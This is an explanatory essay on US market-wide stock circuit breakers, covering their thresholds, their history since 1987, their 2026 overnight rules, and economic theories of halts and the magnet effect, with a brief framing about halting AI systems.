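# Market-wide circuit breakers: automatic trading halts of fixed length and what they show about stopping AI systems

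## What a market-wide circuit breaker is and how its rules developed

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in every stock on a market when a stock index falls a set percentage from the previous day's close. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. No official decides at the time whether to halt trading. The exchanges adopted their first version in 1988, a year after a severe crash, and have revised it several times since. Trading has halted under these rules on five days, one in October 1997 and four in March 2020.

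Computers do most of the trading on a modern stock market, faster than anyone can follow. People have still set rules in advance for when trading must stop, have stopped it, and have argued for almost forty years about whether stopping helped. Anyone deciding how to halt a fast-moving AI system faces some of the same choices, with a much shorter record to draw on.

### The market that the rule stops

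A stock index combines the share prices of many companies into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies and gives the bigger ones more weight. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which the circuit breaker used until 2012, covers 30. Because the S&P 500 gives bigger companies more weight, falls in a few very large ones can take it much of the way to the level that triggers a halt. On 5 November 2026, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, and the chipmaker Nvidia, down 9.3%, contributed by far the most to the fall.

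An index future is a contract on the value of an index at a later date. It lets an investor sell the whole market in one trade instead of selling 500 stocks one by one. The main contract, the E-mini S&P 500, trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) through most of the night as well as the day, so bad news usually shows in the futures price before the stock exchanges open. Traders who follow both markets buy in whichever is cheaper and sell in the other, so a fall in futures soon becomes a fall in stocks. A halt that covered stocks but not futures would mostly move the selling to futures.

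Market makers are firms that continuously post a price at which they will buy a stock and a slightly higher one at which they will sell it, and they earn the difference. They supply much of a market's liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. In a steep fall, market makers buy far more than they sell, and the shares they hold keep losing value, so many of them offer to buy fewer shares or bid far lower. A sell order of the same size then pushes the price down further than it would have before the fall.

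For most of the day trading is continuous, which means an exchange executes a buy order as soon as there is a sell order at a matching price. At the open and the close, exchanges hold an auction instead. They collect orders for a while, work out the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and execute all those trades at that price. After a halt, they do the same in a reopening auction.

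### How the US rule works

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the fullest account of how the circuit breaker works. The group consisted of the US stock exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, with advisers from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street. Nobody is better placed to explain how it runs, but the members were reviewing their own mechanism, which is a reason for some caution about their verdict on its merits.

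At 7:00 a.m. Eastern Time, and again at 8:00, a data processor shared by the exchanges calculates the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day. From 9:30, when regular trading opens, the processor receives the index's value every second and compares it with those levels. When the index reaches the 7% level, a breach message goes out to the exchanges and to everyone who subscribes to the data feeds. Each stock's primary listing exchange, where the company has formally listed its shares, then issues a separate halt message for that stock, for a total of more than 9,000 messages. Trading also stops in about 900,000 series of options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell a stock at a set price).

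Fifteen minutes later the listing exchanges send resume messages, again stock by stock, and hold their reopening auctions. Other exchanges do not trade a stock until its listing exchange has reopened it and they have received its price bands under limit up–limit down, the separate rule for pauses in single stocks.

For example, the S&P 500 fell 334.89 points in one day during the sell-off of November 2026 and closed at 7,353.73. The previous close was therefore 7,688.62, which is the figure used to calculate that day's thresholds.

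| Halt | Fall from previous close | Index value that triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7%, or 538.20 points | 7,150.42 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Level 2 | 13%, or 999.52 points | 6,689.10 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Level 3 | 20%, or 1,537.72 points | 6,150.90 | Trading ends for the day |

The market closed about 203 points above the Level 1 line. The next morning, the processor would have recalculated Level 1 from the closing value of 7,353.73, setting it at 6,838.97. Because of this daily reset, a slide spread over several days can avoid a halt. Two consecutive falls of 6.9% would take 13.3% off the index without triggering one. Something similar happened in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025) reported that US stocks lost 10% over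 two days, with the S&P 500 down as much as 5.97% on the second day, and the market never halted.

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day. If the index triggers Level 1, recovers to 5% down and then falls past 7% again in the afternoon, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. From 3:25 p.m. onwards, a fall of 7% or 13% no longer halts trading, and only Level 3 still applies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, permanently approved the rule in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). It explained that the cut-off lets trading continue so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4:00. A halt that starts at 3:24 leaves only about twenty minutes, once it ends, to reopen thousands of stocks and prepare the closing auctions.

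The 15-minute halt is a minimum. The SEC notes that the rule sets no deadline for trading to resume, and each exchange reopens under its own auction procedures. The CTA Plan, which governs one of the shared data feeds, lists these procedures by exchange in its *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). Nasdaq publishes figures on the imbalance between buy and sell orders throughout the halt. Cboe, another exchange operator, starts the quoting period for its auctions five minutes before the halt ends. Orders that were waiting when the halt began stay in place on Nasdaq unless the customer cancels them, while on Cboe what happens to them depends partly on settings that each member firm chooses. If a listing exchange has not reopened a stock 15 minutes after the halt ends, FINRA may let brokers trade it off-exchange, provided that another exchange has begun to trade it. In March 2020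 every stock was trading again within 30 minutes of the halt's end.

After a Level 3 halt, trading does not resume until the next trading day, when the exchanges open at their usual hours, including early sessions. The last trade in each stock is its official closing price. Neither a Level 2 nor a Level 3 halt has yet occurred under the present rule.

CME, which did not subscribe to the stock exchanges' data feeds when the Working Group reported, learns of a breach by telephone. When a halt looks likely, the New York Stock Exchange opens a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, and CME's staff stop futures trading by hand once they hear of the breach. In March 2020 this took them about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the gap. Since October 2020 CME has reopened its index futures after ten minutes instead of fifteen, so people placing orders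 for the reopening auctions in stocks have five minutes of futures prices to go by.

The trigger is the S&P 500 index rather than a traded product, such as a future or a fund that holds the index's stocks. A traded product would give a faster signal, but its price can jump independently of the index. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders drove the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. The index is much harder to move this way because it averages 500 stocks. It depends on its supplier's calculation, though, and the Working Group found that the supplier's three data centres had no completely independent backup. The group called this a single point of failure and asked for a separate calculation by another firm, which the supplier agreed to set up.

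### Four parts of a stop

A stop, in a market or anywhere else, has four parts that its designers can choose separately: the trigger, the length, the restart procedure and the override. The trigger is the condition that starts the stop. The override is the power, if anyone has it, to prevent the stop, extend it or end it early.

A mechanical stop follows a rule that sets the trigger, length and restart procedure in advance, leaving no decisions to be made at the time. A discretionary stop depends on a person or body deciding whether to impose, extend or lift it.

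The US circuit breaker is almost purely mechanical. Anyone can calculate its trigger level in advance. The halt lasts either 15 minutes or the rest of the day, and trading restarts with an auction under published procedures. The sequence that the Working Group describes has no step at which an official may waive or shorten the halt. Cboe's systems even hold back a resume message that arrives before the 15 minutes are up. There is still some discretion, because CME staff have to act on what they hear on the call, and an exchange can keep an individual stock shut under a separate halt when the rest of the market reopens.

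Separating these parts is useful because complaints about "circuit breakers" are usually about only one of them. The trigger is at fault if trading halts on a fall that the market would have absorbed without trouble, and the restart is at fault if half the stocks still have no price when the halt ends. Changing one part does not fix another, and nearly all the changes US exchanges have made since 1988 concern the trigger and the length.

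### From the crash of 1987 to the thresholds of 2012

When the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, no rule existed for halting the whole market. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, reported on the crash in January 1988. Its report, usually called the Brady Report, made the argument on which the American rules are still based. In a passage that the Working Group quotes, the task force wrote that the breakdowns that interrupted trading that October became "ad hoc circuit breakers, reflecting the natural limits to market liquidity". The task force thought it far better to design coordinated halts beforehand than to be at the mercy of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

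The task force's argument applies only to falls large enough to exhaust liquidity. The task force assumed that trading would stop in such a fall anyway, once buyers had gone and systems had failed, so it compared a halt everywhere at once under known rules with a piecemeal stoppage. In a smaller fall, a halt interrupts a market that would have continued to function, and some other benefit has to justify it. The choice of threshold is therefore important, and the exchanges have changed it repeatedly.

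The main versions of the rule were as follows, by the date on which the SEC approved them.

| Date | Trigger (fall from previous close) | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%) | 1 hour |
| | Dow down 400 points (then 19%) | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow down 250 points (by then 4.5%) | 30 minutes |
| | Dow down 400 points (by then 7%) | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow down 350 points (then 5.4%) | 30 minutes |
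| | Dow down 550 points (then 8.5%) | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10% | 1 hour; 30 minutes from 2:00 p.m.; none from 2:30 |
| | Dow down 20% | 2 hours; 1 hour from 1:00 p.m.; rest of the day from 2:00 |
| | Dow down 30% | Rest of the day |
| May 2012 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes; none from 3:25 p.m. |
| | S&P 500 down 13% | 15 minutes; none from 3:25 p.m. |
| | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |

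The percentages in brackets show the first problem with the rules. The exchanges had set the triggers in points, so as stock prices rose, the same point fall became a smaller percentage decline. A 250-point fall was much less severe in 1996 than in 1988. In effect, the rule had become almost three times as sensitive without anyone changing it. The exchanges' amendment of July 1996 changed only the length of the halts, which it cut by half on the ground that markets and brokers could now process a large volume of one-sided orders much more quickly.

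They raised the triggers half a year later, to 350 and 550 points, and the SEC said then that it would be important to revisit such figures at least once a year. Even yearly review was too slow. Nine months later, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had risen enough that 350 points was 4.54% of it, down from 5.4%. That afternoon the circuit breaker halted the market for the first time and then closed it early, on a total fall of about 7%. The industry and the SEC staff who studied the day both concluded that declines of this size did not justify a halt. The staff wanted to reserve halts for abrupt falls so large that liquidity might run out and exchanges might start closing one by one, without coordination. This was the Brady Report's reasoning with a higher threshold.

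In April 1998 the exchanges therefore switched to triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. This ended most of the drift, but not all of it, because the exchanges still converted the percentages into points, and did so only once a quarter, using the average close of the previous month. After a sharp rise or fall within the quarter, the points set for the "10%" trigger no longer equaled 10% of the index.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 tested the wider thresholds. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then rebounded within minutes. Trading in stocks never halted. The usual explanation is that the fall didn't reach the 10% threshold, but the table shows that the 1998 rule also had no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. In the last ninety minutes of the day, only a fall of at least 20% would have stopped trading, so it would have continued even if the Dow had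 lost 12%.

Losses that afternoon were also very uneven. About 86% of securities had a lowest price less than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. level. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent. A much smaller safeguard did operate in the futures market, where CME's systems automatically paused trading in the E-mini contract for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m. after a rapid 5% drop. The Dow stopped falling at about the same minute. The timing suggests that the pause may have helped, but a single coincidence cannot show that it stopped the decline.

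It isn't clear what a market-wide halt would have added. Under a 7% trigger, the exchanges would have halted trading in every stock for 15 minutes, longer than the whole fall took, at prices not far from the bottom. Buyers might have gathered in that time and the reopening auctions might have eliminated the absurd prices, or owners might have grown more frightened. An index trigger is also poorly suited to a crash in which one stock in seven collapses while the rest fall by less than 10%. Regulators seem to have recognized this, since they dealt with single stocks separately. They banned stub quotes, which are placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody means to trade at them, and introduced pauses for individual stocks, which limit up–limit down later replaced.

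In 2012 the exchanges and the SEC changed nearly every part of the market-wide rule. They replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 because the S&P 500 is broader and matches the main futures contract. The processor now computes the thresholds every day. They also shortened the halts from as much as two hours to 15 minutes, to suit high-speed computer trading, and moved the latest time for a Level 1 halt from 2:30 to 3:25 p.m. The Working Group writes that in choosing thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, the industry had in effect decided to "split the difference" between the triggers that had proved too tight in 1997 and those that had proved too loose in 2010.

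That candid description should lower confidence that 7% is the right number. The exchanges raised the thresholds after an episode in which they thought the halt had come too soon, and lowered them after one in which no halt had come. They do not appear to have measured, either time, how far prices fall before liquidity runs out, which is the relevant quantity under the Brady Report's argument. The Working Group admits that nobody can set the levels with "surgical precision", but defends them on the grounds that such large falls are rare. From 1962 to the time of its report, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more below the previous close on only 16 days. That is about once every four years on average, so the trigger at least does not interrupt ordinary trading.

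The only serious challenge to these numbers since then came in 2016, when a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee recommended raising the threshold from 7% back to 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling had sped up as the market neared its threshold, the so-called magnet effect. The exchanges kept 7%. Their rule remained a pilot until 16 March 2022, when the SEC made it permanent because the mechanism had worked as designed in March 2020 and had done no apparent harm. The SEC considered it unproven that the halts had calmed the market.

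The approval also changed how the recalibration happens. Between 1988 and 2012, the thresholds mostly changed only after an embarrassment. Now exchanges and the larger trading firms must test the system every year. The exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any halt, and they must review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5% or an exchange changes its reopening procedure. A fall like the one on 4 April 2025 therefore requires a review even if it doesn't trigger a halt.

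### The rule in December 2026

The thresholds, halt lengths and 3:25 cut-off appear not to have changed since the 2022 order. A filing by Cboe (2026) reorganises the halt rules of one of its exchanges and puts the market-wide circuit breaker provisions under a new heading. Trading hours are changing far more than the halt rules. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, were due to open an overnight session on Sunday 6 December 2026, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., as the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) reported in the preceding days. Three smaller exchanges have approval to do the same, and regular trading hours are unchanged.

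The market-wide circuit breaker does not cover those new hours. Its processor starts checking the index at 9:30 a.m., and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), which governs protection at night, adds no market-wide trigger. It relies on a price band for each stock. The lower edge is 20% below the official close or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper edge is 20% above the higher of the two. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band. Trading does not pause automatically when a stock sits at the edge, but the listing exchange may halt the stock, for instance when orders keep arriving at prices beyond the band. A stock halted this way stays halted until the night session ends.

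Under the night rule, a halt is triggered at discretion, cannot end before a fixed time and cannot be overridden once it is in place. The SEC's reason for the long halt is that a stock should reopen in a later session, when more people are there to trade it. SEC staff put overnight trading at only about 0.9% of US share volume, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), though the volume had more than quadrupled in a year. The night session also opens without an auction, according to Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026), so trading starts without a single opening price.

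Overnight trading rules for stocks and futures do not fit together well. CME does not allow its stock-index futures to trade more than 7% lower overnight (the limit was 5% until October 2020), and it calls a contract at that floor "limit-down". A fund that holds the same 500 stocks can now fall 20% on an exchange during the same night. If very bad news arrived at midnight, sellers who could no longer get out through futures could sell the fund instead, in a thin market with no automatic pause. At 9:30 the processor would compare the index with the previous afternoon's close, and a Level 1 halt could follow within seconds of the opening, as it did on 16 March 2020.

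The exchanges describe the 20% bands as a first phase. They chose 20% because private trading venues that already operate at night use it, and they plan to propose a revised rule after collecting data from the new session.

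## Theory: why a halt may calm a market and why its approach may speed the fall

The Brady Report defended planned halts by comparing them with the breakdowns that would stop trading anyway. It left open whether a halt helps a market that is still working, and economists have disagreed about this since the exchanges adopted the first rule. Some argue that a pause brings buyers back. Others argue that traders who see a halt coming sell sooner, so the rule adds to the fall. Both can be true of the same day, since the first effect occurs during a halt and the second in the minutes before it.

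### Buyers who cannot tell what price they will get

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes the best-known case for halts. It starts from the two basic kinds of order. A market order buys or sells at whatever price is available when it reaches the exchange. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and waits if nobody offers that price or a better one. In the ideal market of economic theory, every trader would know the final price before deciding how much to buy, but neither kind of order makes that possible. This hardly matters on a quiet day, because the price barely moves between sending an order and trading.

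In a crash, uncertainty about the price at which an order will trade matters a great deal. Suppose a fund thinks a stock is worth $50 and sees that the last trade was at $46. Thousands of orders may reach the exchange before the fund's own, and if most come from buyers, the fund may pay $51 on a market order. A limit order at $46 prevents that, but the fund still has to guess how much to buy. If the price keeps falling to $40, the fund would rather have kept its cash, and if the price rebounds at once, the order never trades.

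Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. A sensible buyer responds by ordering less or waiting. When many buyers wait, each new sell order meets fewer bids and moves the price further, which makes the next price even harder to guess. In their models, a large enough surge of selling drives the price far from the level that would balance supply and demand. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, add from the same work that buyers also don't know how many other buyers are still watching, and that the well-informed tend to leave when they think uninformed selling is moving the price.

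A halt that ends in an auction removes much of this uncertainty. If the published imbalance shows that sellers are offering three million shares and buyers want only one million, a fund knows roughly how scarce buyers are. Every order in the auction fills at the same price, so the fund can bid for a large amount at up to $46 without worrying that somebody else will pay less a second later. The benefit comes from what traders learn during the halt, so a halt with no published imbalance would help much less.

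Greenwald and Stein claim only that circuit breakers may help markets handle a very large volume of orders, if exchanges design and run them properly. If prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, buyers have a good reason to hold back, and a halt mostly postpones the lower price.

Other theorists agreed that the problem existed but doubted that halts would solve it. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Madhavan argued in 1992 that a halt can make things worse when some traders know much more than others, because it removes the prices that the less informed learn from. He favored switching a troubled market to periodic auctions, which would keep producing new prices. The American rules now include a small part of this idea, since CME reopens its index futures five minutes before the stock auctions.

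Researchers also disagree about how halts affect traders' attention. Kodres and O'Brien argued in 1994 that halts protect people who supply liquidity but can't watch the market every minute. Fong replied two years later that informed traders who can count on a halt to alert them have less reason to watch, which leaves the market thinner between halts.

Halts might also interrupt a run, in which holders sell because they expect others to sell first, much as depositors empty a sound bank. In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) formally modelled the popular idea of a "cooling-off" period during such runs and tested the model in a laboratory. A halt can stop a run or start one, depending on when holders begin to worry about the halt.

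### Sellers who fear being locked in

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) set out the case against circuit breakers. Some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value. For example, a fund may owe cash to departing investors by the end of the day. Normally it would spread its sales over several hours to limit their effect on the price. If a halt looks likely, it sells sooner because it may not be able to sell later. Other funds in the same position do the same at the same time, so the price reaches the threshold sooner. As Sifat and Mohamad describe the model, the effect is worse when liquidity near the threshold is already low.

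In the magnet effect, prices speed up towards a halt threshold because traders rush to trade before the halt. This can happen even if nobody panics or is wrong, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that selling now costs a holder $0.50 a share because the sale pushes the price down. If trading halts before the holder sells, being locked in costs $2.00 a share, since the price may reopen lower and a lender may demand cash in the meantime. If no halt comes, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $2.00 times the chance of a halt. When that chance is above 25%, waiting costs more than selling, so the holder sells early. In general, the holder sells once the chance of a halt exceeds *c/L*, where *c* is the cost of selling and *L* is the cost of being locked in.

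Each early sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. How far the selling spreads depends on how much the holders' lock-in costs differ. The table shows six holders, all with a selling cost of $0.50. Those with the highest lock-in costs might have borrowed to buy their shares, and those with the lowest might be pension funds that won't need cash for years.

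| Lock-in cost if the market closes for the day | Sells early if the chance of a halt exceeds | Lock-in cost of a 15-minute halt | Sells early if the chance of a halt exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 12.5% | $0.91 | 55% |
| $2.50 | 20% | $0.57 | 88% |
| $2.00 | 25% | $0.45 | never |
| $1.25 | 40% | $0.28 | never |
| $1.00 | 50% | $0.23 | never |
| $0.80 | 62.5% | $0.18 | never |

In the first example, a halt closes the market for the day, and each sale raises the chance of a halt by eight percentage points. If the chance starts at 12%, nobody sells. If it starts at 13%, the first holder sells and raises it to 21%. That is enough to make the second holder sell, which raises it to 29%, and then the third, which raises it to 37%. The selling stops there because the fourth holder won't sell until the chance reaches 40%. One extra point of risk at the start has led to sales that add another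 24. If the chance starts at 19%, five of the six holders sell and it reaches 59%. A market can therefore seem calm at one distance from the threshold, yet a slightly smaller distance can set off a series of sales.

The right-hand columns show why a short halt should cause less early selling. If prices move at random, uncertainty about future prices grows with the square root of time. Closing the market for the day a quarter of the way through a 390-minute session locks holders in for about 292 minutes. That is almost twenty times as long as a 15-minute halt, but only about 4.4 times as risky. Dividing the lock-in costs by 4.4 reduces the $2.00 holder's cost to $0.45, which is less than the cost of selling now, so this holder would wait even if a halt were certain. With the short halt, nobody in the table sells early until the chance of a halt passes 55%.

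The square-root rule covers only the risk of a price change. It leaves out holders who need cash within ten minutes, for whom a short halt can be as bad as a long one. A 15-minute halt can also keep people out for longer, since some stocks reopen late and a second halt may follow. If the second threshold closes the market for the day and is close to the first, as in China in 2016, holders face the situation in the left-hand columns again as soon as trading restarts. This danger is smaller in the United States, where the Level 2 halt takes a further fall of six percentage points to trigger and lasts only 15 minutes.

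The cost of selling also rises above $0.50 as bids disappear. At $1.00, a holder who stands to lose $2.00 in a halt would wait to sell until a halt was 50% likely, which slows the chain of sales. But a holder who expects the cost to double has a further reason to sell before it does.

Subrahmanyam's later model (1997), which Sifat and Mohamad also summarise, considers traders large enough to affect whether a halt happens. In it, informed traders who see the threshold coming may withdraw from the market temporarily to avoid triggering a halt, which leaves fewer people for others to trade with. He suggested that regulators make the trigger partly random, at their discretion, so that nobody could plan around it. The calculation above depends on the link between the index level and the chance of a halt, which a partly random trigger would weaken. It would also give up an advantage that the Brady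 Report claimed for planned halts, which is that everybody knows the rule beforehand.

### A market with nothing wrong with it

Most of these models assume a defect in the market, such as orders that carry too little information or traders who must sell at any price. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) examines how a halt affects a market with no such defect. Its model has become the main theoretical argument that a market-wide circuit breaker can make a fall worse. An earlier version under the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through the model with numbers.

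The model covers one trading day and one stock, which represents the whole market and makes a single payment at the end of the day. News about that payment arrives continuously, and all investors see it at the same time. In the simplest version, one of the two groups of investors estimates the payment's growth correctly, the other is too pessimistic, and neither changes its mind on learning what the other thinks. This disagreement gives them a reason to trade. The draft notes that differences in their willingness to bear risk could do the same.

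The optimists borrow to hold more stock than their own money would buy. The pessimists sell short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Both positions are safe only while trading continues, because both groups can then adjust their holdings after every small change in the price, before losses use up their wealth. If the market closes, they can't do this, and the payment might be worth less than the optimists owe.

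Each investor in the model values final wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Such an investor will not accept even a tiny risk of losing everything. So by the time trading stops, the optimists must have sold every share they bought with borrowed money, and the pessimists must have closed their short positions. The pessimists are the only other investors, so they have to hold the shares that the optimists sell. The price has to drop until the pessimists are willing to put all their money into a stock they think overvalued.

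The effect on the price can be written down exactly. While trading continues freely, the price *S* is a weighted average of what the two groups think the stock is worth:

*S* = 1 / (*w*₁/*S*₁ + *w*₂/*S*₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two valuations and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the groups' shares of total wealth. If optimists with 90% of the wealth value the stock at $100, and pessimists with 10% value it at $98, the price is $99.80. At the moment of closure the price is the lower of *S*₁ and *S*₂, here $98, so the pessimists alone set it, however small their share of the wealth. The halt therefore adds more volatility when the pessimists are few, a result the draft calls surprising, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

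Everyone in the model can foresee this, so the circuit breaker lowers the price even before trading halts. Bad news now lowers the price both by reducing the expected payment and by bringing closer the moment when the pessimists set the price. In the draft's main example, the payment has a daily volatility (a measure of the typical size of its changes) of 3%, and the market closes for the day if the price falls 5% from its opening level. The optimists own 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists value the stock 2% lower at the start of the day. A quarter of the way through the day, the price can be up to 1.2% lower than it would be on the same news without a circuit breaker. At the threshold, the price's volatility reaches 6%, so news that lowers the expected payment by 1% lowers the price by about 2%. Without a circuit breaker, the price's volatility never rises much above 3.2%.

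The optimists' behaviour explains the rise in trading. With no halt ahead, they would buy more as the price fell, because the stock would look cheaper to them. With a halt ahead, they buy less, then start to sell, and at the threshold they sell the last of the holdings they bought with borrowed money all at once. In the draft, Chen and colleagues compare this to predatory trading, in which traders sell to push down a price that others will be forced to accept, except that here the optimists' sales push down the price they must accept themselves. In the 2024 article, they report that trading spikes near the threshold and that large falls become more likely relative to large rises. They also report that trading data support the predictions.

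The draft also defines the magnet effect precisely, as the difference between the probability that a market at a given price will reach the threshold within the next ten minutes with a circuit breaker in force and the same probability without one. The effect is close to zero far from the threshold. It grows as the price falls, then shrinks again very near the threshold, where the price is almost certain to get there anyway. History from before a rule existed therefore understates how often the rule will halt trading. The Working Group's count of past falls of at least 7% is open to this objection, since most of them came before the exchanges had a 7% halt.

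The size of the effects in the example is a poor guide to what happens on the New York Stock Exchange. A random walk with 3% daily volatility falls 5% at some point on about one day in eleven, so the example describes either a market in crisis or a badly chosen threshold. The S&P 500 reaches the American threshold far less often. The borrowing in the example is also extreme. By the draft's formula, with no circuit breaker, the optimists begin the day holding stock worth about 3.2 times their wealth, and the pessimists are short stock worth about 19 times theirs.

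The direction of the effects depends on which investors normally set the price. In one version of the draft's model, the payment moves in 500 separate steps and can't fall below about half its starting value, so investors can safely stay somewhat in debt through a closure. When the optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth, the halt still lowers the price and raises volatility. At 90%, the figure used in the main example, both effects reverse, because the optimists can hold the whole market through the closure within a safe level of debt. They then set the price, and the pessimists drop out. The effects can also reverse if investors have enough safe bonds to hold alongside the stock, but the draft argues that bonds are too scarce relative to American shares for this to be normal.

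These checks support the claim that a halt risks pushing the price down when the investors who would normally buy in a fall rely on borrowed money and on being able to sell again at any moment. Hedge funds and market makers often rely on both, but pension funds generally don't.

The draft's results on halt length match the break-even calculation. Chen and colleagues extend the model to a short first halt followed, after a further fall, by a closure for the day. Nobody will carry debt into the short halt either, so the pessimists again set the price. But they pay more than they would before a closure for the day, because they know that trading will probably resume with the optimists back in the market. The circuit breaker also has less effect late in the day, because investors have less time left to disagree about. It lowers the price by at most 0.3% when a quarter of the day remains, compared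 with 1.2% when three-quarters remain.

### Who gains and who loses from a halt

A halt's effect on society depends on whether the trades it prevents would have done any good. A lower and more volatile price is not in itself a loss to society, since every seller has a buyer. The 2024 article finds that halts can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on why investors trade.

Some trading shares risk. A retired couple with most of their savings in stocks may badly need to sell when prices fall, and an insurance company with spare cash may be content to buy. Both are better off after the trade, and a halt that blocks it leaves the risk with the people least able to bear it. Other trading is speculation on mistaken beliefs. People with wrong beliefs lose money on average to people with right ones, so closing the market for a few hours reduces their expected losses. In the 2017 draft, they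 finish the day richer on average with a circuit breaker than without one. In the model, halts lower welfare when most trading is risk sharing and can raise it when irrational speculation dominates.

Chen and colleagues deliberately modelled a market without flaws. In a draft of March 2017, they objected that theories which assume a broken market start very close to their conclusion, because a broken market obviously calls for intervention. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own model. In a market where everyone sees the same news and can always trade at a known price, there is no transactional risk for a halt to reduce, so a halt can help only by keeping people from foolish trades. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes the same division across the literature: models that give traders unequal information favour halts, while models that follow prices close to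 the threshold tend to find a magnet effect. The two groups differ more in what they assume about a falling market than in how they think halts work.

In the 2017 draft, a circuit breaker also makes daily price swings of more than 6% rarer when pessimism grows as prices fall, though swings of between 4.5% and 6% become more common. Fewer extreme lows during the day could mean fewer forced sales by investors whose lenders check the value of their holdings hourly. The relief may be brief, since the lenders will check again when trading resumes.

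Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) study the same trade-off through runs in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, and get a more useful answer about where to put the threshold. Their model has two periods, and in either one a shock may leave all investors suddenly needing cash. A market maker who dislikes holding too many shares buys what they sell, at a price that falls with every sale, and no investor knows their place in the queue. Investors hit by a shock ought to sell. But even with no shock in the first period, some sell to get ahead of the crowd in case one comes in the second. These early sales serve no purpose if no shock comes, and if one does, they only change who sells first, with no gain to investors as a whole.

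Both groups send the same orders, so an exchange can't stop the early sellers without also stopping the people who need cash. The best threshold therefore depends on which group is likely to be larger. When a shock has probably already arrived, the threshold should be loose so that people who need cash can sell. When a future shock is fairly likely, many of the sellers are trying to sell before it arrives, and a tight threshold is better.

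The worst case is a tight threshold when a future shock is possible but unlikely. The threshold stops the price from falling far, which limits what early sellers can lose, so more people sell early. In the break-even example, this is the same as lowering the cost of selling now. If that cost falls from $0.50 to $0.30, the holder with a $2.00 lock-in cost sells once the chance of a halt passes 15% instead of 25%. A cautious exchange that tightens its threshold after a scare may therefore increase selling.

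In an interview with Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises exchanges to set the threshold in proportion to the market's normal volatility, so that an emerging market would have a wider one than the United States. Exchanges may be tempted to do the reverse, because a tight limit looks most reassuring in a volatile market.

### Triggers other than price

Chen also doubts that price alone is a good trigger. A 7% fall may mean that buyers have vanished, or that the market has absorbed very bad news. He wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder. Madhavan had proposed one such sign in 1992, the gap between the best price at which traders will buy and the best at which they will sell. That gap can stay narrow through a large fall if market makers are still trading, and it widens when they leave.

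Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, suggest that exchanges halt trading when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level. Their model starts from the price a stock would have without a circuit breaker and adds the effect of investors' expectations about a halt. Those expectations move the price, and the new price changes the chance of a halt, which moves the price again. In the model, a price threshold is enough to draw the price towards it. Anticipation of a halt adds less volatility when the trigger is volatility than when it is price.

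A price trigger at 7% halts a market that slides 7% over five hours but not one that drops 4% in three minutes. A volatility trigger would probably do the opposite. That fits the Brady Report's concern with liquidity running out, because a sudden drop is more often a sign of missing buyers. A volatility trigger also gives holders less warning of a halt, and so less chance to rush to sell before it. With a price trigger, anyone can see that an index is half a percentage point from the threshold, and the market may stay there for an hour while holders decide whether to sell.

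A volatility rule has weaknesses. Rushed selling raises volatility, so early sellers could still bring on the halt they fear, and Lera and colleagues claim only to reduce the problem. Markets also move violently for good reasons, for instance in the minutes after a central bank's announcement. Someone must also decide how to measure volatility and over how many minutes. The present American rule requires only one subtraction and one percentage, which anyone can check before the market opens. Traders would find a volatility rule harder to game, but also harder to predict.

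### How trading data could prove the theories wrong

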